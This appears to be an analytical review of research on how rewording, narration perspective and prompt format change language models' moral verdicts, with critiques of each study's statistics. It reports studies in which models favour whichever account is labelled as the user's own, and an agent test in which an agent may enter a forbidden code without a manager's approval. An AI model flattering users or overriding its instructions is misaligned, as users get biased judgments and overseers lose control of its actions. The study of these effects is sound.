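A judge often learns about a situation from one of the people in it. If two residents quarrel about noise, the housing association's judge may read a complaint written by one of them, or a caseworker's summary of it. The summary doesn't change anyone's values and supposedly doesn't change the facts. Experiments with moral dilemmas measure how much such a retelling can change a verdict. They ask for the model's own verdict, so the model has no preference description to follow.

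Earlier studies disagreed about how stable such verdicts are. Scherrer and colleagues surveyed models' moral choices in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), which a later review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), cites as evidence that models' moral beliefs are inconsistent when the input changes. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave models a popular political questionnaire. The answers changed when the researchers paraphrased the questions, stopped requiring the models to pick an option, or changed how they made them pick one. Moore and colleagues found more stability in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024). The larger models they tested were about as consistent as people when questions were paraphrased, though less so on controversial topics.

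### Eleven edits to 2,939 stories

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report the largest experiment of this kind. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The judge could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

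Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each story in eleven ways, which fall into three families:

- **Surface edits** delete a minor sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one, such as "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season."
- **Point-of-view edits** remove all traces of Reddit. One version keeps the narrator's "I" and ends with a question like "Am I at fault?" The other tells the story in neutral language about "the main person".
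- **Persuasion cues** add a sentence that makes the narrator look better or worse, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all now superseded, judged each original story three times and each altered version once, giving 129,156 judgments of altered stories. A verdict on an altered story counts as a flip if it differs from the judge's most common verdict on the original.

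Two reviewers checked 100 altered stories by hand, answering five yes-or-no questions about each. Both found the core conflict intact in all 100, and 94 passed overall with both reviewers. They agreed much less about unintended changes, which one reviewer found in 19 stories and the other in 8. They gave the same answer for 75 stories, so both flagged only one story, and at least one reviewer flagged 26.

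"Core conflict intact" is also a much looser standard than the six dimensions Weng and colleagues used to certify rewritten policies. In a story about body image, one surface edit deleted the sentence giving the narrator's age, height and weight. At least three of the four judges changed their verdicts, and the loss of those details may well have justified the change.

### How many verdicts changed

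| Judge | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point-of-view edits | Three repeats not all the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond chance, because 7.5% lies within the 4% to 13% range in the last column. But that column isn't a repeat baseline for these flip rates, because three runs have more chances to disagree with one another than one new run has to differ from the majority.

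Suppose a judge gives the less likely of two verdicts with probability *p*. Three runs will fail to match with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), while a fourth run will differ from the majority of the first three with probability

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*(1 − *p*))

The second figure is always between one third and two thirds of the first. Chance alone should therefore flip about 3% to 6% of verdicts on average, and 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1. So the surface edits probably had a small effect, about 5 or 6 points for GPT-4.1. The effect of the point-of-view edits is far too large for chance to explain.

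### What the point-of-view edits changed

The 24.3% reflects more than the change in point of view, though, because the judge's instructions changed too. For the original stories, the prompt named the Reddit forum as the source, and the judge answered with the forum's abbreviations, such as "NTA" for "Not the Asshole". For the first-person versions, the prompt didn't mention Reddit, and the labels were plain ones like "Not_At_Fault". The third-person versions used a third set of labels.

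The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person versions didn't change who tells the story. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" These versions still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person ones. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from something other than the move from "I" to "the main person", such as the new labels or the missing reference to Reddit. Judging the original stories with the new labels would have shown how much the labels contribute.

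Both edits made the judges less likely to blame only one side and more likely to blame everyone or no one. One possible reason is that the judges infer from the forum's name what kind of story to expect. More than half of the verdicts on the original posts cleared the narrator and blamed the other person.

### Persuasion cues

An irrelevant edit should not change the verdict, but a persuasion cue may contain evidence. A narrator's admission of having reacted this way before is a new fact. Friends' opinions are weaker evidence, and *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, explicitly treats third-party reactions in such posts as evidence. For such cues, the direction in which verdicts flip is more informative than the number of flips.

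| Added sentence, for example | Meant to | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel like I messed up here" | Increase blame | 10.5% |
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | Increase blame | 11.6% |
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | Increase blame | 12.1% |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | Reduce blame | 11.0% |
| "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | Reduce blame | 9.1% |
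| "They've done this kind of thing before" | Reduce blame | 10.6% |

The three cues against the narrator worked as intended. Among flips that changed whether the narrator was judged at fault, 1,931 went toward blame and 601 away from it. Criticism from friends had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

The cues in the narrator's favour backfired overall, with 1,404 flips toward blame and 938 away from it. Not every edit seems to have this effect, since the surface edits produced about 240 flips toward blame and 490 away from it, based on subtracting the other families from the reported totals. Self-justification increased the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

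Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. But the instructions for adding self-justification also required Gemini to remove anything that contradicted it, and in one story it removed "I felt bad for blowing up". A narrator who no longer regrets shouting at someone has arguably behaved worse.

Something similar happened in a story about a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. She asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, and he tried to change her mind, which upset her. Three of the four judges originally blamed no one. He had closed by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and the edit replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three judges then blamed him. He now sounds surer of himself, and he no longer specifies which of his actions the judge should assess.

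### Why close cases flip

To measure how uncertain a judge was about a story, the researchers had it judge 200 of the originals 15 times each and calculated the normalized entropy:

NE = −(1/log 5) Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. NE is 0 if all 15 runs agree, and 0.31 if 12 blame the narrator and 3 blame no one. Depending on the judge, the predicted flip rate after an edit was 15% to 25% for stories with an NE of 0.05 and 35% to 55% for those with an NE of 0.4. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, although the paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71.

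We'd expect this if an edit slightly changes how blameworthy the narrator appears. A small change can reverse the order of two verdicts that are almost tied, but it leaves a verdict that is far ahead in first place.

The original verdict was also a good predictor of whether a judge would change it. Judges changed a verdict of "no one at fault" 54.0% of the time, "everyone" 50.6%, "the narrator" 29.8% and "the other person" only 8.9%. These rates can't be averages over all the edits, because the overall flip rate would then be at least 18%, and it was 12.4%. The order of the verdicts is probably still right. A judge who blames no one often sees the two sides as about equal, so a small push in either direction can change the verdict.

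Weng and colleagues' safety judges, by contrast, flipped about as often on clear records as on ambiguous ones. The two results are hard to compare because experts labelled those records as clear or ambiguous, while this experiment measured ambiguity by the judges' own uncertainty. The split among Reddit commenters would have been a more independent measure.

The changes were often important. In 58% of flips, the judge changed its verdict on whether the narrator deserved any blame. This share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen, which seldom gave the intermediate verdicts.

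### Asking for the verdict differently

The researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict, using 1,200 original and altered stories. Normally the judge gave its verdict first, then explained it. In one variant it explained first, and in another the researchers moved the instructions to the system message. In a third, the judge got only the story and replied freely, and another model inferred the verdict from its reply. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the normal one on 100 unaltered stories.

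| Judge | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | Free reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |

Across all 1,200 stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva report 67.6% agreement between the structured ways of asking, with a kappa of 0.55. Their results for individual models imply a higher average of about 73%. They conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything else they changed, a dependence they call "moral scaffolding".

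That ranking is uncertain because the two experiments used different mixes of stories. The 1,200 stories were divided equally among the four main verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's judgments. In the full collection, over half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. A sample with more close cases will produce more flips whatever the researchers change, and more by chance too. The system-message variation also shortened the definitions of the verdicts as well as moving the instructions.

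The free-reply column needs even more caution. Two people also classified 59 of the replies, and the model that inferred the verdicts agreed with one of them 48% of the time and with the other 56%. It found no verdict in 40% of the replies, while the two people found none in 15% to 19%. It was much better at telling whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. On that question, 775 flips went toward clearing the narrator and only 100 toward blame, so the models do seem to be more lenient when nobody asks them for a verdict. A housing association that tests its judge with fixed labels but lets it reply freely to residents could be misled about how the judge treats them.

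### Explanations and reasoning

A judge's explanation might show that a retelling made it less sure. The researchers counted confident words like "clearly" and subtracted tentative ones like "perhaps". Third-person stories raised this score by 0.082 per 100 words, the largest change for any edit. That is about one word in every 1,200, which a reader of one-paragraph explanations would not notice, though the researchers describe the shift as substantial.

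Longer reasoning made little difference to stability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured ways of asking 67.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning version of V3, was consistent 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was at 78.4%, well above GPT-4.1's 58.9%, but those two models differ in more than their reasoning.

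The researchers then searched the written reasoning for signs that a model was checking its conclusion, for example by making the best case for the person it was about to blame. The verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time when all three runs on a story contained such checks, and 76.2% of the time when none did. This is probably because hard cases lead to both checking and disagreement, not because checking makes verdicts unstable.

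Their evidence for this explanation is shaky, though. They infer that the story itself prompts the checking because when one model checked its conclusion on a story, the others did so 85.2% of the time. That is striking if 45.8% of all reasoning contained a check, the figure given in the paper's main text, but the appendix gives 85.6%, which would mean there is no pattern.

The checks also varied in quality. Half of Claude's reasoning contained a check that could plausibly have changed its conclusion, compared with 14% for QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that often wrote "but wait" without really reconsidering.

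### Newer models

Newer models seem to handle plain paraphrases well. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas in two wordings each. Each model gave the same verdict for both wordings on nine or ten of the dilemmas. But ten pairs is a small sample. A judge that changes its verdict on 20% of pairs would do as well 38% of the time.

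Madur also compared each model's verdicts with and without its reasoning mode on 100 dilemmas. The majority verdict changed in 1% of cases for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Agreement between the models over all 100 dilemmas hardly changed. Reasoning appeared to bring them closer together on the 21 dilemmas where they had disagreed without it, but some of that shift would happen anyway when researchers retest the cases with the most disagreement.

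The best recent evidence on retellings comes from *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* by Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026). They took Reddit posts whose top commenter had blamed the poster and rewrote them in the third person, calling the poster "Person A". Models gave open-ended answers to both versions, and an LLM compared how much fault the two answers assigned to the poster. A case scores 1 if the first-person version gets the milder verdict, 0 if the third-person version does, and ½ if the verdicts are the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they didn't favour the person telling the story. The older Llama 4 Scout favoured that person slightly, at 0.56.

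A score of 0.50 doesn't mean that the verdicts stayed the same. A judge that is milder to the narrator in 20% of cases and harsher in another 20% also scores 0.50. The reported margins of error give a rough idea of how many verdicts changed, because every changed case is half a point away from ½ and so widens the margin. If *f* is the share of changed cases, *n* the number of cases and SE the standard error, then

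*f* ≈ 4 × (*n* × SE² + (score − ½)²)

Claude's score was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.50 on 200 posts. That interval implies that about 13% of its verdicts changed, with a range of 9% to 19% because of rounding. Gemini's interval implies about the same. In the older experiment, point-of-view edits also changed whether the narrator was judged to be at fault in about 13% of judgments. The methods differ, and both figures may include verdicts that changed by chance, but the newer models may not be much steadier on individual stories, even though they show no bias on average.

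How the question is asked also matters. When Isley and colleagues told Claude to engage more receptively with the narrator's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so an instruction about tone had made its verdicts milder toward the narrator. When Claude wrote its answer first and then revised only its tone, the score was 0.48.

Two smaller studies suggest that a bias toward the narrator may remain in ambiguous situations and longer conversations. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models adopted the narrator's reading of an ambiguous social situation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a gap that could be due to chance. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash advise on romantic conflicts told from either partner's side. Differences between the two versions were modest in the first reply but grew as the conversation continued.

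### Should it matter who tells the story?

A changed verdict after a retelling is an error only if the retelling kept everything relevant to the verdict, which is hard to guarantee. In one third-person version, "my ex" became "their partner", and "his old gaming chair" became "an old gaming chair". If the dispute is about who should have the chair, the word "his" may matter. Neutral language can also remove the narrator's contempt or remorse. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can change how responsible or deliberate someone seems.

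A retelling that keeps every fact can still affect what a reader should believe, because people choose their words for reasons. Suppose a 500 ml glass contains 250 ml of water. Research described in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* found that people are more likely to call the glass "half full" if it used to be empty than if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half full" can therefore reasonably guess that someone has been filling it, even though "half empty" describes the same amount of water.

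Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call this information leakage. They argue that two descriptions should lead to the same choice only if they are information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant. This condition is stricter than logical equivalence, and it undermines many classic demonstrations that people are irrational, possibly including the survival and mortality statistics that Tversky and Kahneman used. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that people often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to two frames, and that hearing the arguments for and against consistency hardly changes their view.

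The argument implies that Reddit stories told with "I" and with "the main person" are not information equivalent. If a narrator writes "I asked him politely", a sensible reader allows that the request may not have been so polite. A neutral report that the main person asked politely sounds as if someone with no stake in the matter has confirmed it. A judge that treats the second version as more reliable is responding to a real difference between the texts.

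The case against is that the people in the story did the same things in both versions. If a resident gets a worse verdict for writing a complaint personally than a neighbour gets when a caseworker writes it, the association is treating them unequally. The supposed information is also false in these experiments, because no neutral observer confirmed anything and Gemini only rewrote the narrator's account. The judge's inference may be reasonable given what it was told, but it leads to a verdict that the facts don't support.

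Christian and Mazor (2026) avoid most of this dispute in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 conflicts from both parties' perspectives, always showed the judge both accounts in full, and swapped only the labels "my side" and "their side". The judge had the same accounts either way, so the labels seem to add no relevant information. They compare the ideal to an impartial spectator who doesn't know which party is "me".

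GPT-4.1 fell well short of that ideal. Labelling an account as the user's own raised the log-odds of siding with it by 9.3 on average, enough to turn a 1% chance into 99%. In a minority of disputes, the label had the opposite effect. Christian and Mazor stress that a bias against one user doesn't make up for a bias in favour of another, so an average bias of zero isn't good enough. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be biased toward the user made it biased against the user. Hiding which party is the user removes the problem, because a judge that sees only "Person D" and "Person Q" can't favour whoever is asking.

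The housing association could do the same with the quarrel about noise by collecting both residents' accounts and replacing their names with letters. If it has only one account, it can at least add a sentence to both versions saying that the residents agree on these facts. There is then much less reason to treat the caseworker's summary as more reliable than the complaint, so a verdict that changes between the two is better evidence of prompt fragility.

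Preference descriptions need the same care. If "I care most about quiet" is reworded as "The resident cares most about quiet," it could be a caseworker's impression from one phone call. A judge might reasonably give the second version less weight unless the prompt says that the resident has confirmed it.

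## Moral context and question wording compared with human responses

To estimate how much an edit should change a judge's verdict, researchers often use human responses as a benchmark. They give people both versions of a dilemma, measure how much their answers change, and compare that with the change in the model's answers.

### Three edits that move people

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas with two options, one of which breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". They then used GPT-4o to add features that, according to earlier psychological research, affect human judgments. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The edits were:

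- **Consequences:** killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang".
- **Emotion:** a recording contains the hostages' screams and pleas for help.
- **Relationship:** the hostages are "your family".

The edits were supposed to leave the outcomes unchanged. But the first edit mentions further crimes, which the original text doesn't, so a judge that became more willing to kill the leader after that edit would be responding to a new reason.

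The measure is the contextual preference shift:

Shift = P(rule-breaking option | edited dilemma) − P(rule-breaking option | original dilemma)

Each probability comes from 60 answers, ten for each combination of three question forms and two option orders. Averaging over the forms and orders makes it unlikely that either explains the shift.

Nearly all of the 22 models moved toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1 moved by only 4 to 5 points, and turning on its reasoning changed these figures by less than 2 points.

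For the human comparison, 132 volunteers, mostly young Europeans, answered 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma. People moved in the same direction as the models:

| Edit | People (95% interval) | Average of 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 8.3 points (4 to 13) | 9.5 points |
| Emotion | 10.5 points (4 to 18) | 7.4 points |
| Relationship | 12.2 points (5 to 19) | 5.8 points |

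The last column is a simple average of the models' results for the four moral rules the survey covered, and it includes dilemmas the volunteers didn't see.

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that consequences move most models more than emotion or relationships do, while emotion and relationships move people more than consequences do. But the intervals for people overlap so much that another survey could easily put these factors in a different order. The survey also told people to go with their gut feeling, which the researchers note may have weakened the effect of consequences.

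The researchers also tested whether each model shifted most on the same dilemmas as people did. The correlations averaged only 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the edit, but the human data are too noisy for a fair test. About 33 people answered each version of a dilemma. If *p* is the share choosing the rule-breaking option, *p*(1 − *p*) is typically about 0.2, so the shift on a single dilemma has a standard error of about √(2 × 0.2/33) = 0.11, or 11 points. After the consequences edit, people's shifts had a standard deviation across dilemmas of about 11 points too, so chance could account for nearly all of the variance that the models were supposed to predict. For the other two edits, it could account for about half. Splitting the volunteers into two random groups and comparing the groups' shifts would have given a rough estimate of how well any model could do.

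In some dilemmas, though, models and people differed greatly. In one about banning a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm, mentioning the consequences shifted people's choices moderately but made some models reverse theirs completely. In dilemmas with an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, all three edits shifted people's choices a lot but hardly changed the models'.

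Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their study has no irrelevant edits for comparison. The consequences and emotion edits made the dilemmas 10 to 12 words longer on average. Adding a neutral sentence of that length would have shown whether extra text alone has an effect.

### "Should I act?" and "should I refrain?"

Human data are especially useful when an edit changes models' answers but not people's. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to emulate people's decisions in realistic dilemmas or give advice on them, and gave people the same dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a moral rule conflicted with a cost-benefit calculation, the models usually favoured doing nothing. People have this omission bias too, but it was stronger in the models.

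In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues also found that most models, unlike the participants, tended to answer "no" regardless of how the question was worded. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

Suppose a tenant finds out that a neighbour is secretly subletting a flat, and asks a model for advice. Answering "no" to "Should I report my neighbour?" means advising the tenant to keep quiet, while answering "no" to "Should I keep quiet about my neighbour?" means advising the tenant to report. A model that answers "no" to both questions gives contradictory advice. A model with only an omission bias would be consistent, answering "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

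*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) describes such effects with a simple model:

P = σ((*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)

Here P is the probability that the answer favours reporting, *θ* is how strongly the model leans toward reporting, *m* is the effect of the wording, and *s* controls how decisive the answers are. As before, σ turns log-odds into a probability. A tendency to say "no" lowers P in the first question and raises it in the second.

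With *θ* = 0.5, *m* = 1.5 and *s* = 1, the model favours reporting 27% of the time when asked about reporting and 88% of the time when asked about keeping quiet. With a much stronger lean toward reporting (*θ* = 3), the figures are 82% and 99%. The wording reverses the usual advice only when *m* is larger than the size of the lean, |*θ*|, so reversals are most likely in close cases.

Asking both questions also helps to correct the bias. The log-odds in the first example, −1 and 2, average 0.5, which is the value without any effect of wording. Omission bias doesn't cancel because it favours keeping quiet under both wordings. To detect it, a tester has to change what happens if the tenant does nothing. For example, the tenant might already have sent a complaint and be deciding whether to withdraw it.

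404 Media illustrates the effect of inaction with the example of someone who hates their job, but whose work helps many people, so the altruistic choice is to stay. People chose altruistic options about half the time, whether or not this required action. The models matched that rate only when the altruistic option required action.

Both biases appeared again in a third study, which had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that the biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

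A simulated resident with some omission bias may be imitating people accurately. Accurate imitation doesn't explain a bias toward "no", since the people in these studies didn't have one. If a housing association asks "Should we approve plan A?", it should also ask "Should we reject plan A?" and check that the answers lead to the same decision.

### Relabelled options in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave such dilemmas to models and found that the models, like people, generally preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

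Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a flaw in the way Takemoto's program generated the dilemmas. "Case 1" saved the larger group in 75% of the dilemmas where the two groups differed in size, and it saved the pets in 75% of those between humans and pets. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favor saving larger groups and to favor pets over humans.

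The study tested four open models, all now old, on the balanced dilemmas with 16 versions of the prompt. Some versions changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and others changed the order or punctuation. On average, switching from the original prompt to another version changed 21% of the answers from the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. Only 12.6% of its answers stayed the same across all 16 versions, but this test is much stricter because a single change is enough to fail it. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some changes came from chance, and the study did not repeat the same prompt to measure how many.

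For a closer look, Oh and Demberg used dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one way. They counted an answer as changed unless the original prompt and two altered ones all gave the same result. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Difference between the groups | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Number of lives | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Age | 59% |
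| Fitness | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

A model choosing at random would fail to give three matching answers 75% of the time, so the tested model's choices between men and women were close to random. Oh and Demberg take the overall instability as evidence that these models can't reason about moral dilemmas. But someone who thinks gender shouldn't affect who survives would also have to choose arbitrarily. The model was much steadier where most people see a morally important difference. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, it was also right 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters.

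Oh and Demberg write that such small changes to a prompt would not substantially affect people, but they didn't test this. The original survey shows which groups people prefer to save, but not how often they change their minds when the labels change. The claim is plausible because freelancers in the study by Subasic and colleagues handled reworded instructions much better than models did.

### Three standards for a changed verdict

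Comparisons with people can mix up three standards for how a verdict should move:

- **As people do:** it moves about as far as people's answers do.
- **As the stated values require:** it moves only if the edit changes which option best fits the stakeholder's priorities.
- **As a good argument would require:** it moves if the edit adds a good reason for the other option, even one the stakeholder would reject.

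The lung cancer experiment that Tversky and Kahneman discuss, in which more people preferred radiation to surgery when the statistics gave death rates instead of survival rates, shows how these come apart. Suppose a judge represents a patient whose description says "I don't want an operation, even if that means a much shorter life." The right response to an edit then depends on the standard:

| Edit | As people do | As the stated values require | As a good argument would require |
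|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rates become the equivalent death rates | Toward radiation | No change | No change |
| New evidence shows that surgery adds more years than doctors thought | Probably toward surgery | No change | Toward surgery |

A judge that copied people would become more likely to choose radiation after the first edit, although nothing that matters to the patient has changed. It must therefore sometimes have chosen surgery before the edit, against the patient's wishes. A judge that followed the best medical argument might be a useful adviser, but after the second edit it would fail as the representative the patient asked for, because it would replace the patient's priorities with its own.

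It can also be unclear whether people's reactions are justified. *A moral Turing test* (2026) notes that people are less willing to sacrifice one person if they have to push that person onto the tracks themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether having to push the person matters morally, so a model that shows the same reluctance is not necessarily right. Sauter and Schirmer similarly warn that making models as sensitive to family ties as people are could copy a human bias in favour of one's own group.

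A judge that represents a particular stakeholder should usually be assessed against that stakeholder's stated values. The main exception is a judge that has to predict behaviour. If the housing association wants to know how residents will vote, the judge should reproduce their reactions to the ballot paper's wording, even the unreasonable ones.

Sauter and Schirmer consider it unrealistic to expect individual users to set out a complete moral framework, and a description of their values will leave some questions open. But average human responses aren't a good way to fill the gaps. The survey's statistical model allows people to differ in how ready they are to break rules, but assumes that each edit affects everyone's log-odds equally. It therefore can't show whether the 12-point shift for relationships came from many people moving a little or a few people moving a lot.

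Different stakeholders also need different amounts of sensitivity. Sauter and Schirmer tried to adjust this in Llama 3.1 8B by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They subtracted the activations for the original dilemmas from those for the edited ones, averaged the differences, and added or subtracted multiples of that average as the model read new dilemmas. Their fitted results imply that the strongest setting for reducing sensitivity lowered the average shift from 9 points to −2 for consequences and from 6 to −3 for relationships. For emotion, the shift fell from 2 to −11, so the model now moved away from breaking the rule when it read about suffering. The method can change how much context matters, but someone still has to decide how much it should matter to the stakeholder.

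Suppose the resident who cares most about quiet learns that the noisier plan would provide a flat for their sister. Many people would switch to that plan, but the description doesn't say whether this resident values family more than quiet, so the association should ask. If the resident says quiet still comes first, the judge should keep choosing the quieter plan.

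## Agents facing reworded dilemmas with rising stakes

Unlike the judges in the earlier experiments, which only gave verdicts, an AI agent can act on its verdict, and when it has to act it can't hedge or present both sides. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested whether nine models working as agents decide the same way when their situation is reworded, and whether their decisions change sensibly as the stakes rise. They conclude that such agents are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply", where alignment means getting an AI system to follow human norms, values or intentions.

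### Three dilemmas and 10,500 trials

In each trial, the model receives a scripted history that leads up to one decision, which it makes by using or not using a software tool. The researchers wrote the dilemmas so that both options are defensible.

| Scenario | Action the researchers count | What rises over five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical spill | Entering a code to stop a leak, which an engineer requests but the agent's instructions forbid without a manager's approval | Harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school |
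| Upsell | Recommending an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who once declined one because of the cost | Extra cost, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension |
| Privacy | Telling a customer what a data policy says, although the instructions favour sending a link | Sensitivity of the data, from name and email to medical records |

The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and combined them with the five levels of stakes. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times at temperature 0.7.

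Each scenario also has two versions that settle the dilemma. For the spill, a manager approves the code in one version, and nobody needs to act immediately in the other. In both, everyone involved wants the same thing, and the agent has permission to do it. These versions add 50 combinations with 20 runs each, so a model goes through 25 × 100 + 50 × 20 = 3,500 trials per scenario and 10,500 in total.

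### Separating wording from chance

Verdict stability, *S*, measures how much the agent's behavior varies between paraphrases. Suppose that at one level of stakes, an agent acts in 90%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 20% of runs under the five wordings. These rates are invented. Their average is 60%, and their variance is

(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4²)/4 = 0.085

Some of this is chance, because each rate comes from only 100 runs. An agent that acts 60% of the time whatever the wording would still show a variance of about 0.6 × 0.4/100 = 0.0024. Subtracting that leaves 0.0826. The largest possible variance for five rates is 0.30, when three are at one extreme and two at the other. If all five levels of stakes looked like this one, stability would be

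*S* = 1 − √(0.0826/0.30) = 0.48

When the levels differ, the researchers average the fraction under the root across levels first.

The subtraction serves the same purpose as a repeat baseline. It makes little difference with 100 runs per wording, but with ten runs, an agent that acts half the time under every wording would score only about 0.71 without the subtraction, even though wording has no effect on the agent.

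### Switching once and switching back

As the stakes rise, an agent may stick with its decision or change it, but it shouldn't switch back and forth. Libert and colleagues call this monotonicity. They average the agent's rate over the five wordings at each level, then measure the total movement *T* between neighbouring levels and the net movement *N* from the lowest level to the highest. The score *M* is *N*/*T*, after an allowance for reversals due to chance. An agent with no reversals beyond chance scores 1.

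| Invented agent | Rate of acting at levels 1 to 5 | *T* | *N* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Gradual | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| Oscillating | 20%, 80%, 30%, 70%, 40% | 180 | 20 | 0.12 |

The threshold agent makes sense because it waits for approval when the leak is small and breaks the rule when it is serious. The oscillating agent is more willing to act at level 2 than at level 3, which no view about how much harm justifies breaking the rule could explain. Weng and colleagues' change from a strict safety policy to a lenient one had only two steps, too few to reveal such a reversal.

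An agent that ignores the stakes also gets an *M* of 1, and so does one that becomes less willing to stop the leak as it gets worse. The researchers accept movement in either direction because they don't want to build in a moral view. If a simulated resident cares about quiet, though, the tester knows which way the verdicts should move as noise rises and can require them to move that way.

Averaging over the wordings first can also hide reversals. Suppose an agent's rates are 0%, 60%, 20%, 80% and 100% under one wording, and 0%, 0%, 60%, 40% and 100% under another. Each sequence falls once, but their average (0%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 100%) rises at every step.

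Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found a similar effect in real models. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven principles such as fairness and loyalty. They then checked whether the answers formed a ranking, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is also worse than C. The models' more likely answers formed a ranking in 36 of 60 sets of questions, whereas random answers about seven principles would do so only 0.2% of the time. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, listing the two violations in the opposite order changed the ranking or the places where it broke down. Averaging all of a model's answers produced a consistent ranking for four of the five models, but none of these rankings matched any of the individual sets it came from.

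### Coin flips and settled cases

Decisiveness, *D*, is low when an agent acts in about half of the runs:

*D* = 1 − 4 × average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is how often the agent acts at one level of stakes. *D* is 1 if the agent always or never acts at each level, and 0 if it acts half the time at all of them. Waiting for a human counts as decisive as long as the agent does it consistently.

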